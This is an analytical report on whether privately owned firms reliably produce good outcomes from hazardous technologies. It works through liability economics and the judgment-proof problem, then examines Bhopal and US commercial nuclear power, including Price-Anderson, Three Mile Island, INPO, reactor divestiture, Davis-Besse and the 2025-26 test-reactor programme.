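# Do Private Firms Reliably Produce Good Outcomes from Hazardous Technologies?

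## The question, its terms and the economics behind it

Private companies have built, owned or run many of the technologies that can hurt people on a large scale. Investor-owned utilities operate nuclear reactors. For decades, chemical firms sold leaded petrol and chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the refrigerants and propellants that thinned the ozone layer. Private manufacturers build airliners, private operators launch rockets and satellites, and a handful of companies develop the most capable artificial intelligence systems. The results have varied widely. Commercial flying became one of the safest ways to travel, while leaded petrol damaged the health of children around the world before governments banned it.

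The pursuit of profit affects safety through two well-known mechanisms. Firms have customers to keep and property to lose, which pushes them towards safety. But they can also collect the gains from a dangerous product while strangers bear the losses, which gives them less reason to be careful. Which mechanism dominates depends mostly on who gets hurt, how soon, whether anyone can trace the harm to its source, and how large the damage is compared with what the firm owns.

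### Terms

In this report, a private firm is a company owned by private investors. Governments often pay for or regulate these firms' technologies. For example, a government can buy launches on a privately owned rocket, and a privately owned airline flies only aircraft that a public authority has certified. A good outcome in a privately owned industry is therefore not necessarily due to private ownership.

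A hazardous technology is one that can seriously harm people who did not choose to use it, whether through accident, misuse or normal operation. A parachute is dangerous but does not meet this definition, because the jumper takes nearly all the risk. Leaded petrol is included because it harmed the public even when it worked as designed. Airliners are a borderline case, since they can kill people on the ground but most of their victims are paying passengers.

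"Beneficial" means that the gains exceed the harms, counting everybody, including bystanders, and comparing the outcome with what people would otherwise have used. This definition doesn't depend on intentions. *Which Future?* (Nielsen 2026), an essay on the risks of transformative technology, points out that the inventors of asbestos, DDT, leaded petrol and CFCs all meant to help humanity.

"Reliably" could mean that firms produce a good result in most cases, or that they never produce a catastrophic one. Suppose an industry yields $500 million of net benefit every year, but each year also carries a 0.1% chance of an accident that does $1 trillion of damage. The industry does good in 999 years out of 1,000, so it meets the first standard but not the second. It also does more harm than good on average, because the expected accident loss is $1 billion a year, twice the benefit. A rare outcome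 so severe that it can outweigh a long run of ordinary results is called a tail risk, and most of the serious disagreement about private firms and hazardous technology is about such risks.

### Why profit can produce safety

A company whose toasters electrocute people stops selling toasters because buyers hear about the deaths, go elsewhere, and sue. This doesn't require the firm to be virtuous or a regulator to know anything about toasters.

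Reputation extends the same pressure over time. A firm that expects to be in business for decades can lose far more in future sales after an accident than it pays in damages. Owners also want to protect their equipment. A reactor, a refinery or a launch pad may be worth billions intact but become a net liability after an explosion. This gives the owner a reason to prevent explosions even without considering the neighbours, and many of the precautions that protect the plant also protect them.

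Nielsen calls the result "market-supplied safety" and argues that it works well where the harm to consumers is immediate and visible. His example is aviation. He once asked the deputy head of safety at a major airline what one change he would make if he could make any. The man immediately answered that rear-facing seats would be very slightly safer, but that airlines won't install them because passengers hate them. Nielsen takes this as a sign of how strong the demand for safety is in aviation. It could also show that customers buy only as much safety as they want at the price and comfort they want. That may be the right amount when the risk falls on the customers themselves.

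### Where the incentive gives out

Problems arise when a transaction harms someone outside it and the firm does not pay for that harm, which economists call an external cost. Leaded petrol gave the buyer a smoother engine and earned the seller money, but it exposed children near roads to lead. Neither the buyer nor the seller had a financial reason to stop. Satellite operators face a similar problem, known as a commons problem, because each bears only part of the damage from the debris it leaves in a shared orbit.

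Delay weakens the incentive even where the firm will eventually pay. At a discount rate of 8% a year, a $1 billion liability due in thirty years has a present value of about $99 million, and most of the managers making the decision will have retired by then. Difficulty in tracing harm also weakens the incentive. If victims can prove the cause of their illness in only one case out of ten, the firm faces a tenth of the cost. Nielsen classes asbestos, cigarettes and sugar as harms that are slow to appear, and water pollution, air pollution and fire as harms whose cost falls on third parties or the public at large. Fire safety is an example of the alternative to relying on the market. As of 2014, the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on it, including materials, building codes and detection, and many people dislike the codes and would skip them if they could.

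Courts are supposed to make a firm pay for all the harm it does, so that it bears the external cost and takes the right precautions out of self-interest. But a firm cannot pay more than it owns. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) shows that liability beyond a person's assets does not add to deterrence. Someone with $30,000 treats an accident that would create $100,000 of liability exactly as he would treat one that created $30,000, because he loses the same amount either way.

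In Shavell's model, a party spends *x* on care, which lowers the probability *p(x)* of an accident that does harm *L*. The socially best level of care minimises *x + p(x)L*, the cost of care plus the expected harm. A risk-neutral party with assets *y* smaller than *L* minimises *x + p(x)y* instead, so it takes less care, and below some level of wealth it takes none. Limited assets also distort the decision whether to undertake the activity. Shavell gives the example of an electric utility with assets of $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses, because it can lose at most $100 million.

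For example, suppose a firm worth $10 billion has a 0.1% chance each year of causing an accident that does $1 trillion in damage, and a safety measure costing $50 million a year would halve that chance.

| | Society as a whole | The firm |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the accident happens | $1 trillion | $10 billion |
| Expected yearly loss at 0.1% | $1 billion | $10 million |
| Expected yearly loss at 0.05% | $500 million | $5 million |
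| Yearly saving from the measure | $500 million | $5 million |
| Saving less the $50 million cost | gain of $450 million | loss of $45 million |

The firm rejects a measure that repays society ten times over. It would start to find the measure worthwhile only if it were worth $100 billion. Reputation and the value of the plant don't rescue the calculation, because the $10 billion already includes them: a company's market value is what investors will pay for its equipment, its good name and all its future profits together. Everything the owners can lose is in that figure. (Managers can lose other things, such as their liberty and their peace of mind, and plenty of engineers would fight for the measure anyway. The table describes the financial incentive, and some people behave better than their incentives.)

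Switching from strict liability to a negligence rule helps only a little. Under strict liability, which the table assumes, the firm pays whenever it causes an accident. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took too little care. Shavell shows that this strengthens the firm's incentive to take care, since proper care removes its liability. In the example, the most the firm would pay for the safety measure rises from $5 million to $10 million a year, but the measure costs $50 million.

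Compulsory insurance looks more promising. Firms in this position underinsure when insurance is voluntary. For the man with $30,000, seven-tenths of the premium on a $100,000 policy would pay for losses he would never have borne. If the state makes the firm in the table buy full cover at a fair price, the firm pays $1 billion a year without the safety measure and $500 million with it, so spending $50 million on the measure saves it money. This works only if the insurer can check whether the firm takes the precaution. If it can't, then in Shavell's model the fully insured firm has nothing left to lose and takes no care. Shavell thought insurers could easily verify that a safety device was in place but might struggle to tell how well a utility trained its reactor operators. The insurer must also have the trillion dollars, because one with less would itself be judgment-proof.

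The remaining remedies also have drawbacks. The state can require a minimum level of assets, but Shavell (2005) warns in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that such rules may exclude parties with few assets who ought to be allowed to take part. His earlier paper gives the example of a chemical plant that might do several million dollars of damage but whose expected losses are only about $100,000. An operator able and willing to pay that $100,000 ought to be free to run the plant, even without millions in assets. Courts can hold a parent company liable for harm its subsidiary causes, which works if the parent has money and controls what the subsidiary does. Criminal penalties can deter people who have no assets, at some public expense. Regulators can order precautions if they know which ones are needed, but a firm that complies still doesn't pay for the accidents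 that happen anyway, so it may build too many plants. Governments sometimes reduce firms' liability instead by setting a liability cap, a legal limit on what a firm must pay after an accident, as the United States did for nuclear power.

### Bhopal

On the night of 2 December 1984, water got into a tank of methyl isocyanate at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, in central India, and more than 40 tons of the gas escaped over the city. The plant belonged to Union Carbide India Limited. Union Carbide Corporation, an American chemical company, owned 50.9% of it, and the Indian government held 22%.

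*The Bhopal disaster and its aftermath* (Broughton, 2005) reports that three weeks before the leak, staff had switched off the scrubber meant to neutralise escaping gas. They had also drained the coolant from the tank's refrigeration unit to use elsewhere, and the flare that should have burned off the gas had been out of action for three months. The plant was running at a quarter of its capacity, and local managers had received orders in July to close it and prepare it for sale. The argument that owners protect valuable equipment offers little reassurance here, because the equipment was no longer valuable. Broughton adds that safety equipment and procedures were far below the standard of the company's sister plant in West Virginia, and that the local government knew of the problems but held back from acting for fear of losing a large employer.

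Estimates of the Bhopal toll differ. Broughton gives about 3,800 immediate deaths, and cites estimates of up to 10,000 deaths in the first few days and reports of 15,000 to 20,000 premature deaths over the next two decades. In *Union of India & Ors. versus M/S. Union Carbide Corporation & Ors* (2023), the Supreme Court of India gives the Indian government's count as 5,295 deaths, 35,455 temporary disabilities and 527,894 minor injuries.

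India sued for about $3.3 billion. In 1989 it settled for $470 million, assuming about 3,000 deaths, 20,000 temporary disabilities and 50,000 minor injuries. By October 2003, according to Broughton, 554,895 injured people and 15,310 survivors of those killed had received awards, with the families of the dead receiving an average of $2,200. An equal split of the original $470 million among all these recipients would give each roughly $820 before interest.

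Investors were relieved by the Bhopal settlement, and Union Carbide's shares rose about 7% on the announcement. The Los Angeles Times' *Bhopal a Hard Lesson in Value of Safety Rules* reported the company's statement that the settlement would take 50 cents a share from a 1988 profit of $5.31. *Union Carbide Corp* (1989), in the same paper, put that year's net income at $662 million after the charge, up 185%. *Union Carbide's Bhopal Settlement Is a Disaster in Itself*, an opinion piece also in the Los Angeles Times, put the insurers' share at about $200 million, with another $250 million coming from a company reserve fund. In 1986, before the settlement, analysts quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Outlook for Bhopal settlement gives Carbide sounder footing* already expected a failed takeover bid to do the company more lasting damage than the gas leak.

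The Bhopal settlement is partly an example of the judgment-proof problem. The Indian subsidiary's assets were around 1 billion rupees, less than a seventh of the settlement. The Supreme Court of India gave that as one reason to settle, because India would have had to enforce any larger judgment in American courts, where Union Carbide could have challenged it. The parent company had far more and could easily afford the settlement, which was small because it put a low value on the victims. The Los Angeles Times calculated that $1 million for each of 38,300 dead or seriously injured people, an award in line with American incomes, would have come to $38 billion and bankrupted the company. Union Carbide was therefore judgment-proof against damages at American levels but not at Indian ones, and either way people in Bhopal bore most of the harm.

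The court disagrees that the sum was inadequate. In 2023 it refused the government's request to reopen the settlement and found that the fund had been sufficient. It also found that interest and a stronger dollar had enlarged the fund, that victims had received nearly six times what motor-accident claims paid, and that 500 million rupees had still not been paid out. It criticised the Indian government most harshly, calling it "gross negligence" that the government had never bought the medical insurance the court ordered in 1991 for at least 100,000 people who might fall ill later. However, the judges were comparing the payments with Indian practice, and deterrence depends on how the payments compare with the harm.

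### Too little of a good thing

External effects can also be benefits. When someone invents a better battery or vaccine, most of the value goes to users and to competitors who copy the idea. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators in the American economy kept only about 2% of the social value of their innovations. If that is roughly right, a project that would cost $1 billion and create $20 billion of value may earn its developer only $400 million, so nobody funds it. Markets may therefore supply too little of good technologies, including hazardous ones, and a government that blocks or delays them can do harm that accident reports don't record.

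The firm in the table bears 1% of the harm from its accident. If it also keeps 2% of the benefit from its product, the two errors might cancel, and its decision about whether to build might be roughly right by luck. This is only a guess for any particular hazardous technology, because Nordhaus's figure is an average over the whole economy. The errors don't cancel in the firm's decision about how carefully to build, because the entire benefit of a safety measure is the harm it prevents, and the firm receives only 1% of that benefit. So one can believe both that companies develop too few new technologies and that they run the dangerous ones with too little care.

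### What a clean record is worth

Firms in dangerous industries often point out that the worst has never happened. Statisticians can use the rule of three to judge how reassuring such a record is. If an event has not occurred in *n* independent trials, we can say with 95% confidence that its probability per trial is below about 3/*n*. This is because, if the true probability is *p*, the chance of *n* trials without the event is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 5% and solving gives a *p* close to 3/*n*, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3.

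The firm in the table has a 97% chance of getting through thirty years without its trillion-dollar accident. If it does, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the risk of 10% a year. The true risk is a hundred times smaller, but thirty years is too short a record to show that. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take 3,000 accident-free years, or thirty from each of a hundred such firms. Even at a risk of 0.1%, the expected loss is $1 billion a year.

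The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and alike. A hundred plants with the same faulty valve are closer to one trial than to a hundred. If engineers redesign a product every year, the evidence from early years is about versions no longer in use. Airlines make millions of flights a year, enough to produce meaningful statistics. For an accident that might happen once in a thousand years, people must rely on near misses, component failures and engineering models, which leave more room for argument.

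### Who controls new technologies, and which ones get studied

One exploratory count of important technologies bears on how often dangerous ones end up in private hands. It was written to help forecast whether the US government will control the first artificial general intelligence. Of 27.5 technologies from between 1880 and 2023, it classed 7.7, or 28%, as developed under US government control, meaning that the government had the power to make at least half of the important decisions about development and deployment. (The numbers are fractional because several parties shared some inventions; the digital computer counts as one-third governmental.) The share was 35% during the world wars and the Cold War and 19% otherwise. It was 38% for projects that would cost over a billion dollars today, scaled to the size of the economy, but that is only three cases out of eight.

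These figures are weak. The 27.5 technologies are not a random sample, and even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 17 percentage points either way. The list omits the gene-editing technique CRISPR and the F-35 fighter. It mixes whole fields, such as nanotechnology, with single laboratory results, and it dates some inventions by the scientific breakthrough and others by first use. The other 72% includes universities and foreign governments as well as private firms. The count shows little more than that US government control of an important new technology has been common but not the norm, and it doesn't measure whether the outcomes were good.

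This report therefore compares eight cases: American nuclear power, Fukushima Daiichi, leaded petrol and CFCs, airliners, rockets, satellites, the internet's infrastructure and frontier AI. Private firms played a large part in each. The harms range from sudden to slow, and the people harmed range from customers to strangers. The cases were chosen by judgement, which could bias the answer in several ways.

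The list of cases probably over-represents extremes, because people write about disasters and triumphs but not about a solvent factory that ran for forty years without hurting anyone. Fukushima is on the list because it failed, so it can help explain how private operators fail but not how often they do. Whole industries are absent, including drugs, dams, mining and most of chemical manufacturing. Adding chemical manufacturing would bring in Bhopal and worsen the overall record. Other omissions make firms look worse than they are. For example, the list leaves out products that companies abandoned early because their lawyers or insurers were alarmed. It also can't include a catastrophe that ended civilisation, because nobody would be left to record it.

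Regulators also oversaw nearly all of these industries, some strictly and some weakly, so the cases can't show what firms would do if left entirely alone. There are also only eight cases. Even if they had been picked at random and had all turned out well, the true failure rate could still be as high as 31%.

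## Commercial nuclear power in the United States

About 95 commercial reactors supply nearly a fifth of American electricity, and investor-owned companies run most of them. Nobody has shown that radiation from one of these plants killed a member of the public. But the plants have cost far more to build than their owners expected, and utilities had stopped ordering them by the end of the 1970s. The industry has accumulated around 5,000 reactor-years (one reactor in service for one year). During that time, about half of the reactors moved from one set of financial incentives to another.

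### From state monopoly to private ownership

The federal government built the first reactors to make plutonium for bombs, and the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave it a monopoly on the technology. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed private companies to own reactors under licence, although the government continued to own the fuel for another ten years. Taxpayers had already paid for much of the research. The water-cooled reactors that utilities adopted were developed from the Navy's submarine programme. At the first full-scale power station, which opened at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in 1957, the government owned the reactor and a private utility ran it.

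A utility needed one licence from the Atomic Energy Commission to build a plant and another to operate it. Congress had also told the commission to promote nuclear power. To separate the two roles, Congress moved regulation to a new agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), in 1974. The NRC keeps inspectors at every plant and can fine an operator or shut a reactor down.

Privately owned utilities faced little competition. Each utility was a local monopoly, and a state commission set its prices to cover its costs and pay a return on the capital it had invested. A utility that closed a reactor for repairs could often charge its customers for the replacement power. This arrangement lasted until the late 1990s.

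### Who pays for an accident

In the 1950s, utilities and manufacturers were unwilling to build reactors without protection from lawsuits, and insurers would not sell them enough coverage. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which capped the industry's liability. Operators bought what private insurance they could, and the government promised a further $500 million. Congress later replaced the government's money with a pool funded by the operators. If an accident causes more damage than the site's insurance covers, every operator in the country must then contribute an equal amount for each large reactor it owns.

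| Year | Insurance for the operator's own site | Contribution to the pool, per reactor | Total available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | $60 million | none | $560 million, mostly from the government |
| 1987 | $160 million | $5 million | about $660 million |
| 2002 | $200 million | $88 million | about $9.5 billion |
| Since 2024 | $500 million | about $166 million | about $16 billion |

The 1987 figures come from *Preparing for the Improbable* (Dubin and Rothwell 1987), and the 2002 figures from the economist Anthony Heyes in the magazine *Regulation* (2002). The plant's owner and its suppliers owe the public nothing for damage above the total. The Act says that Congress will then do whatever it decides is necessary to compensate people, so compensation beyond the cap is not guaranteed. In return for the cap, operators accept strict liability after a large release of radiation. Heyes wrote that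 credible estimates of the off-site damage from a serious accident run as high as hundreds of billions of dollars. If the damage were $300 billion, the present arrangement would cover about 5%.

The liability cap gives operators free insurance, which is a subsidy even in years without a claim. In 1990, Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated its value by extrapolating from the premiums that operators paid for the insured part of the risk to the part that the cap removes. Their estimates ran up to $33 million per reactor per year in 2001 dollars. In 1998, Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes found that Dubin and Rothwell had misread the insurance arrangements, and correcting the error cut the estimates by a factor of about ten.

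Heyes wrote in Regulation that he knows "squat about nuclear power" and that his own estimate was no closer to the truth than the one it corrected. The method assumes that someone at the insurance company knows the real probability of a disaster and has priced it correctly, and he was sure that nobody does. Premiums from the 1980s support his doubt. Dubin and Rothwell calculated that the average premium implied a yearly accident risk of about 0.9% per reactor, thirty times the NRC's estimate, even if 60% of the money went to administration. Heyes's figures are also inconsistent. He says that the corrected subsidy is perhaps 2 or 3 cents per kilowatt-hour, but $3.3 million spread over a reactor's yearly output of about 7 billion kilowatt-hours is only 0.05 cents per kilowatt-hour.

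The cap also affects how carefully owners run their plants, and the design of the pool may matter more than its size. Dubin and Rothwell (1987) modelled how long a utility would wait to install a safety system that the NRC had ordered without setting a deadline. With a pool contribution of $5 million, the best time for the utility to install it was 3.81 years after the order. Raising the contribution to $65 million shortened the wait only to 3.58 years. Adding a 30% discount for reactors with the system shortened it to 1.65 years. Congress has raised the contribution many times over but still charges safe and unsafe operators the same.

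### Deaths avoided and reactors never built

Whether the plants have done more good than harm depends on what would have replaced them. Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson estimated in *The Lancet* in 2007 that coal power in Europe killed about 25 people per terawatt-hour (a billion kilowatt-hours), nearly all through air pollution. Their estimates were about 3 for gas and less than 0.1 for nuclear power. Our World in Data, which includes deaths from the Chernobyl and Fukushima accidents, estimates 0.03 for nuclear power. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution worldwide between 1971 and 2009.

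The 103 American reactors in Hausman's *Essays in Energy and Environmental Economics* (2013) produced an average of 7.27 terawatt-hours each per year between 1996 and 2009, or about 750 terawatt-hours a year in total. At the European death rates, generating that electricity from gas would have caused roughly 2,000 additional deaths a year, and generating it from coal more than 18,000. Gas is the fairer comparison now, since American coal plants have become cleaner and fewer.

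This advantage outweighs the harm from accidents even under fairly pessimistic assumptions. If preventing a death is worth $10 million, a figure in the range American agencies use, the fleet's advantage over gas is worth about $20 billion a year. A $300 billion accident would have to happen every fifteen years to cancel it. The estimate leaves out climate change, which would favour nuclear power further, and the cost of storing spent fuel, which would count against it.

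It also suggests a better defence of the Price-Anderson Act than the ones Heyes considered. He argued that an economist could justify the cap only if it offset another market distortion, and he thought that case hard to make. Air pollution seems a reasonable candidate for such a distortion. At the same value per life, the owners of gas plants escape paying for about $27 million of deaths per terawatt-hour, while even the uncorrected subsidy estimate of $33 million per reactor comes to less than $5 million per terawatt-hour. But a liability cap is a poor way to offset this distortion, because it also reduces what reactor owners lose by being careless. A payment for each clean kilowatt-hour would encourage nuclear power without that side effect.

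New plants are much harder to justify. Georgia Power and its partners finished two reactors at the Vogtle plant in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late. They cost around $35 billion, compared with an original estimate of about $14 billion. The two reactors should prevent around 50 deaths a year compared with gas, a benefit worth $500 million. But a 7% return on the $35 billion construction cost is nearly $2.5 billion a year. In South Carolina, a private utility and its state-owned partner abandoned two reactors of the same design in 2017 after spending about $9 billion.

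Utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978, and then ordered no more for about thirty years. People who blame regulation point out that the rules kept changing during construction, so builders had to tear out finished work while paying interest on their loans. People who blame the industry reply that utilities started building before they had finished designing, and that almost every plant was different. In 1985, *Forbes* called the programme the largest managerial disaster in business history. Slower growth in electricity demand and high interest rates, which no regulator or engineer could have prevented, also did damage.

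The evidence partly supports each complaint. Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues found in 2020 that safety rules explained only part of the rise in construction costs, and that workers at recent sites were up to thirteen times less productive than the industry had expected. Price regulation may also have contributed. A utility that earns a guaranteed return on its capital has a reason to invest too much, and Hausman thinks this may help explain why utilities built nuclear plants.

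Delay may also have improved safety. *Uranium Triangle* (2022), a study of American licensing, finds that a one-standard-deviation increase in state government involvement was associated with a 9% longer wait for an operating licence. It also finds that reactors with longer reviews had fewer reportable safety events once they were running. The second result holds after controlling for many other differences between plants, but it is still a correlation. These findings don't show whether any safety benefit was worth the delay, because a reactor that opens late leaves a coal plant running in the meantime.

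### Three Mile Island and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

On 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania. The reactor shut itself down within seconds, as designed. A relief valve then opened and stuck open, and cooling water drained out through it for more than two hours. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators thought it had closed. They also believed the system had too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the core melted.

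The containment building held nearly all of the radioactive material. The NRC estimated that the two million people living nearby received a smaller average dose than they would from a chest X-ray. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, well below the liability cap.

The owner, General Public Utilities, fared much worse. Dubin and Rothwell report that the clean-up would cost an estimated $1 billion and that the company had to arrange $412 million of credit to buy replacement power. State regulators stopped it from earning a return on the plant, including the undamaged reactor next door, which stayed shut until October 1985. An owner therefore has strong reasons to avoid a meltdown even with a liability cap. But those reasons come from the owner's own potential losses, and the containment building kept the public's loss smaller than the company's.

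No American commercial reactor has melted down since Three Mile Island in 1979. Around 1986, the NRC estimated the chance of a meltdown at 0.03% per reactor-year. Even with a risk that high, there would be a 26% chance of seeing no meltdown in the roughly 4,500 reactor-years since Three Mile Island. Starting the count just after an accident also favors the industry. Including Three Mile Island gives one partial meltdown in around 5,000 reactor-years, or 0.02% per reactor-year, which is close to the NRC's estimate. The record since 1979 may owe a lot to better practice, or something to luck, and it is impossible to tell which from meltdowns alone.

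The accident was preventable. Eighteen months earlier, the same kind of valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, and the operators there had also cut back the emergency cooling. That reactor was running at low power and was not damaged. An engineer at the manufacturer urged his company to send new instructions to every plant with that design, but it had not done so by the time the valve stuck at Three Mile Island.

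In December 1979, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants and pass on lessons like this one. Industry self-regulation is often ineffective, and INPO has no legal power over its members, but *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) explains why it had some force. The owners believed that another accident anywhere could close every plant in the country, so each had a financial interest in the others' competence. The Price-Anderson pool added to that interest, since they would all have to pay for an accident at any plant. They could also share information freely because, as local monopolies, they weren't competing for customers.

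INPO put pressure on the weaker firms by grading every plant and announcing the grades at a private meeting of chief executives. The industry's own insurance company covered only INPO members. When persuasion failed, the NRC could shut a plant. In 1987, the NRC closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after finding operators asleep in the control room. INPO had been complaining about the plant for years, and in early 1988 its president took his criticism of the management to the owner's board. The company's two top executives soon left. It is hard to say how much INPO would have achieved without the NRC's closure order.

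INPO also keeps its plant reports confidential. This probably makes staff more candid with its inspectors, but it prevents the public from checking INPO's work.

### What happened when utilities sold their reactors

Starting in the late 1990s, many states opened electricity generation to competition. Utilities divested 48 of the 103 reactors, either selling them to companies that sold power at market prices or transferring them to subsidiaries that did the same. Some people feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money, while others expected them to manage the plants better. Hausman (2014) investigated which happened in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*.

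The study compares one kind of private owner with another. Divestiture typically moved a plant from an investor-owned utility with regulated prices to an investor-owned company without them. The comparison group included a few publicly owned reactors, such as the federal Tennessee Valley Authority's Watts Bar, but Hausman doesn't analyse them separately. Her results are therefore evidence about whether market pricing makes private plants more dangerous, but not about how private owners compare with public ones.

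Safety was improving across the whole industry, so simply comparing plants before and after their sale would have overstated the benefit of new ownership. Hausman therefore used difference-in-differences. Suppose yearly incidents fell from 1.0 to 0.6 at the plants that were sold and from 1.0 to 0.7 at the rest. Incidents at the sold plants would probably have fallen by 0.3 anyway, so only the remaining reduction of 0.1 is attributed to divestiture. This method works if the two groups would have followed the same trend without the sales. Hausman argues that they would have, because state electricity laws largely determined which reactors utilities sold, and the two groups had similar safety records beforehand.

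Nobody can observe the risk of a catastrophe directly, so she used five measures from NRC data. "Initiating events" are unplanned shutdowns and other unplanned changes in power, of which there were about 0.86 per reactor per year. "Escalated enforcement" covers the NRC's more serious violation notices, fines and orders. She also counted fires and measured workers' radiation exposure, both total and average. She chose measures that operators would struggle to hide. An operator can't conceal a sudden loss of power, for example, because power sent to the grid is metered.

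These are the estimates in Hausman's 2013 version of the study:

| Measure | Change after divestiture | Change for a given level of output |
|---|---|---|
| Initiating events | −17% | −28% (significant at 1%) |
| Fires | −46% | −54% (significant at 10%) |
| Escalated enforcement | −35% (significant at 10%) | −42% (significant at 5%) |
| Total worker radiation | −25% | −93% |
| Average worker radiation | −18% | −69% |

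Every estimate suggests greater safety, but none in the middle column is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Her margin of error for initiating events runs from a fall of about 36% to a rise of about 6%. The data are therefore good evidence against a large deterioration, but they do not prove that safety improved.

The last column, which shows incidents relative to output, looks stronger because divested plants also ran for more of the year. Hausman included this measure because a reactor that runs more has more chances to go wrong. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram had earlier attributed a 10-percentage-point increase in operating efficiency to divestiture, which added more than 40 terawatt-hours a year. Neighbours of a plant should care more about the total number of incidents. For the country as a whole, the extra output counts in the new owners' favour, because at the European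 death rates it would prevent about 110 deaths a year if it replaced gas.

Her explanation is that outages cost the new owners more. By her figures, a nuclear plant cost 2.17 cents per kilowatt-hour to run, and a fossil-fuel steam plant cost 4.05 cents. If the fossil-fuel plant's cost set the market price, a 1,000-megawatt reactor would lose about $450,000 for each day it was idle. A regulated utility could often pass that loss to its customers, but the new owners had to absorb it, and they worked hard to avoid it. One of them, Entergy, flew a specialist and his equipment between reactors on the company jet to repair a generator.

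Hausman's results changed little when she dropped any single plant or year, and most held when she left out the north-east, where most of the sales took place. Violations for withholding information from the NRC, or for punishing workers who raised concerns, were also rarer at divested plants, which makes it less likely that the new owners were simply hiding their problems. However, NRC enforcement had been rising at the divested plants before they were sold, so some of the later fall may be a return to usual levels.

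Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, re-examined the initiating events and reported several problems with the data and methods. After they corrected these, the effect of divestiture was much smaller and less significant, and it became insignificant in every version when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman published a comment in the same issue. Lei and Tsai's result weakens the claim that market pricing made plants safer, at least on this measure, but doesn't suggest that it made them more dangerous.

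Comparison with other countries' reactors is another reason not to give divestiture too much credit. Benson (2019), in *Unbundling the Atom*, accepts that divestiture explains part of the improvement in American reliability, but finds that American plants also run far more reliably than those in other rich countries. Something else, possibly INPO, must explain part of the American performance.

In a summary for the London School of Economics, Hausman says that strict safety regulation is always necessary, because limited liability leaves owners with too little reason to prevent a catastrophe. Her explanation also relies on the NRC, because a hazard that doesn't interrupt production, such as badly stored spent fuel, costs the owner money only if a regulator is willing to close the plant over it. She adds that an owner about to shut a reactor for good may skip repairs, as happened with the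 safety equipment at Bhopal.

### Davis-Besse

The incentive to keep a reactor running can also discourage its owner from stopping to look for problems. This happened in 2002 at Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant where the valve had stuck in 1977. Its owner was FirstEnergy, an investor-owned company.

In 2001, inspectors at a South Carolina plant found serious cracks in the tubes that pass through the lid of the reactor vessel. The NRC asked the operators of similar reactors to inspect theirs by 31 December or explain why they could safely wait. Inspecting required a shutdown, and FirstEnergy wanted to wait until its refuelling stop at the end of March 2002. The NRC drafted an order to shut down FirstEnergy's plant, then settled for a shutdown in mid-February.

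In March, workers found a hole the size of a pineapple in the reactor's lid. Boric acid had leaked through cracked tubes and eaten through six inches of steel, probably over several years. Only a stainless steel lining three-sixteenths of an inch thick still held back the high-pressure water. The lining was not designed to take that pressure, and it had begun to bulge and crack. If it had burst and the backup systems had failed, the core would probably have melted.

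GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), an investigation by Congress's audit agency, concluded that the NRC should have found the corrosion. NRC inspectors at the plant knew of boric acid on the lid and in clogged air monitors, but did not realise what these meant. The NRC had rated the operator a "good performer" throughout the years of corrosion, and therefore inspected it less. The NRC's risk estimate for the delay was flawed and too low, yet still exceeded the level the agency normally accepted. The NRC replied that it must rely on operators for complete and accurate information. It rejected GAO's recommendations for clearer rules on when to close a plant and better ways of spotting trouble early. In 28 years, it had ordered only one operating plant, Peach Bottom, to shut down.

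GAO left the company's conduct to the criminal investigators. The NRC later fined FirstEnergy $5.45 million. In 2006 its nuclear subsidiary agreed to pay $28 million and acknowledged that prosecutors could prove its employees had knowingly misled the NRC. Juries convicted two former employees. The repairs and the two-year shutdown cost more than $600 million, so FirstEnergy had ample financial reason to look after its reactor, but its managers let the lid corrode.

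Davis-Besse also shows that Hausman's measures can miss serious damage. The NRC's performance indicators included the frequency of unplanned shutdowns, which is close to her count of initiating events. They gave no useful warning at Davis-Besse because a plant can run smoothly for years while acid corrodes the reactor lid.

### The reactor programme of 2025 and 2026

In May 2025, President Trump signed several executive orders to speed up the building of reactors. Order 14300 required the NRC to carry out a "wholesale revision" of its regulations and set deadlines for licensing decisions. Order 14301 created a programme under which the Energy Department, instead of the NRC, could authorise test reactors, and aimed to have three of them critical by 4 July 2026. The companies pay all the costs of their test reactors (The Vanguard USA, *Last Energy's Texas pilot reactor clears DOE safety analysis*,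 2026), and they still need an NRC licence to build commercial plants. NPR reported in January 2026 that the department had removed hundreds of pages from its safety and security orders for these reactors and given the new versions to companies before the public could see them.

Four privately developed reactors met the deadline. According to the trade magazine POWER (2026), Antares Nuclear's did so on 4 June, Valar Atomics' on 18 June, Deployable Energy's on 30 June and Aalo Atomics' in the first hour of 4 July. Three of the four were at Idaho National Laboratory, although the order had described a programme for reactors outside the national laboratories. By late November the year's total had reached seven, including two experiments at a government facility in Nevada, according to Freedom Bunker's *Seven Down, Three To Go* (2026).

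A reactor is critical when its chain reaction sustains itself at a steady rate. This happens when *k*, the ratio of fissions in one generation of neutrons to fissions in the one before, equals 1. Below 1, the reaction dies away. The Department of Energy (2026) calls Aalo's test a "zero-power" demonstration, meaning that the reactor reached *k* = 1 while producing almost no heat. The test confirms that the fuel and control rods behave roughly as the designers calculated. It also shows that a new company can obtain fuel, build a core and satisfy the department's reviewers within a year or so, which is impressive for an industry that took over a decade to build Vogtle.

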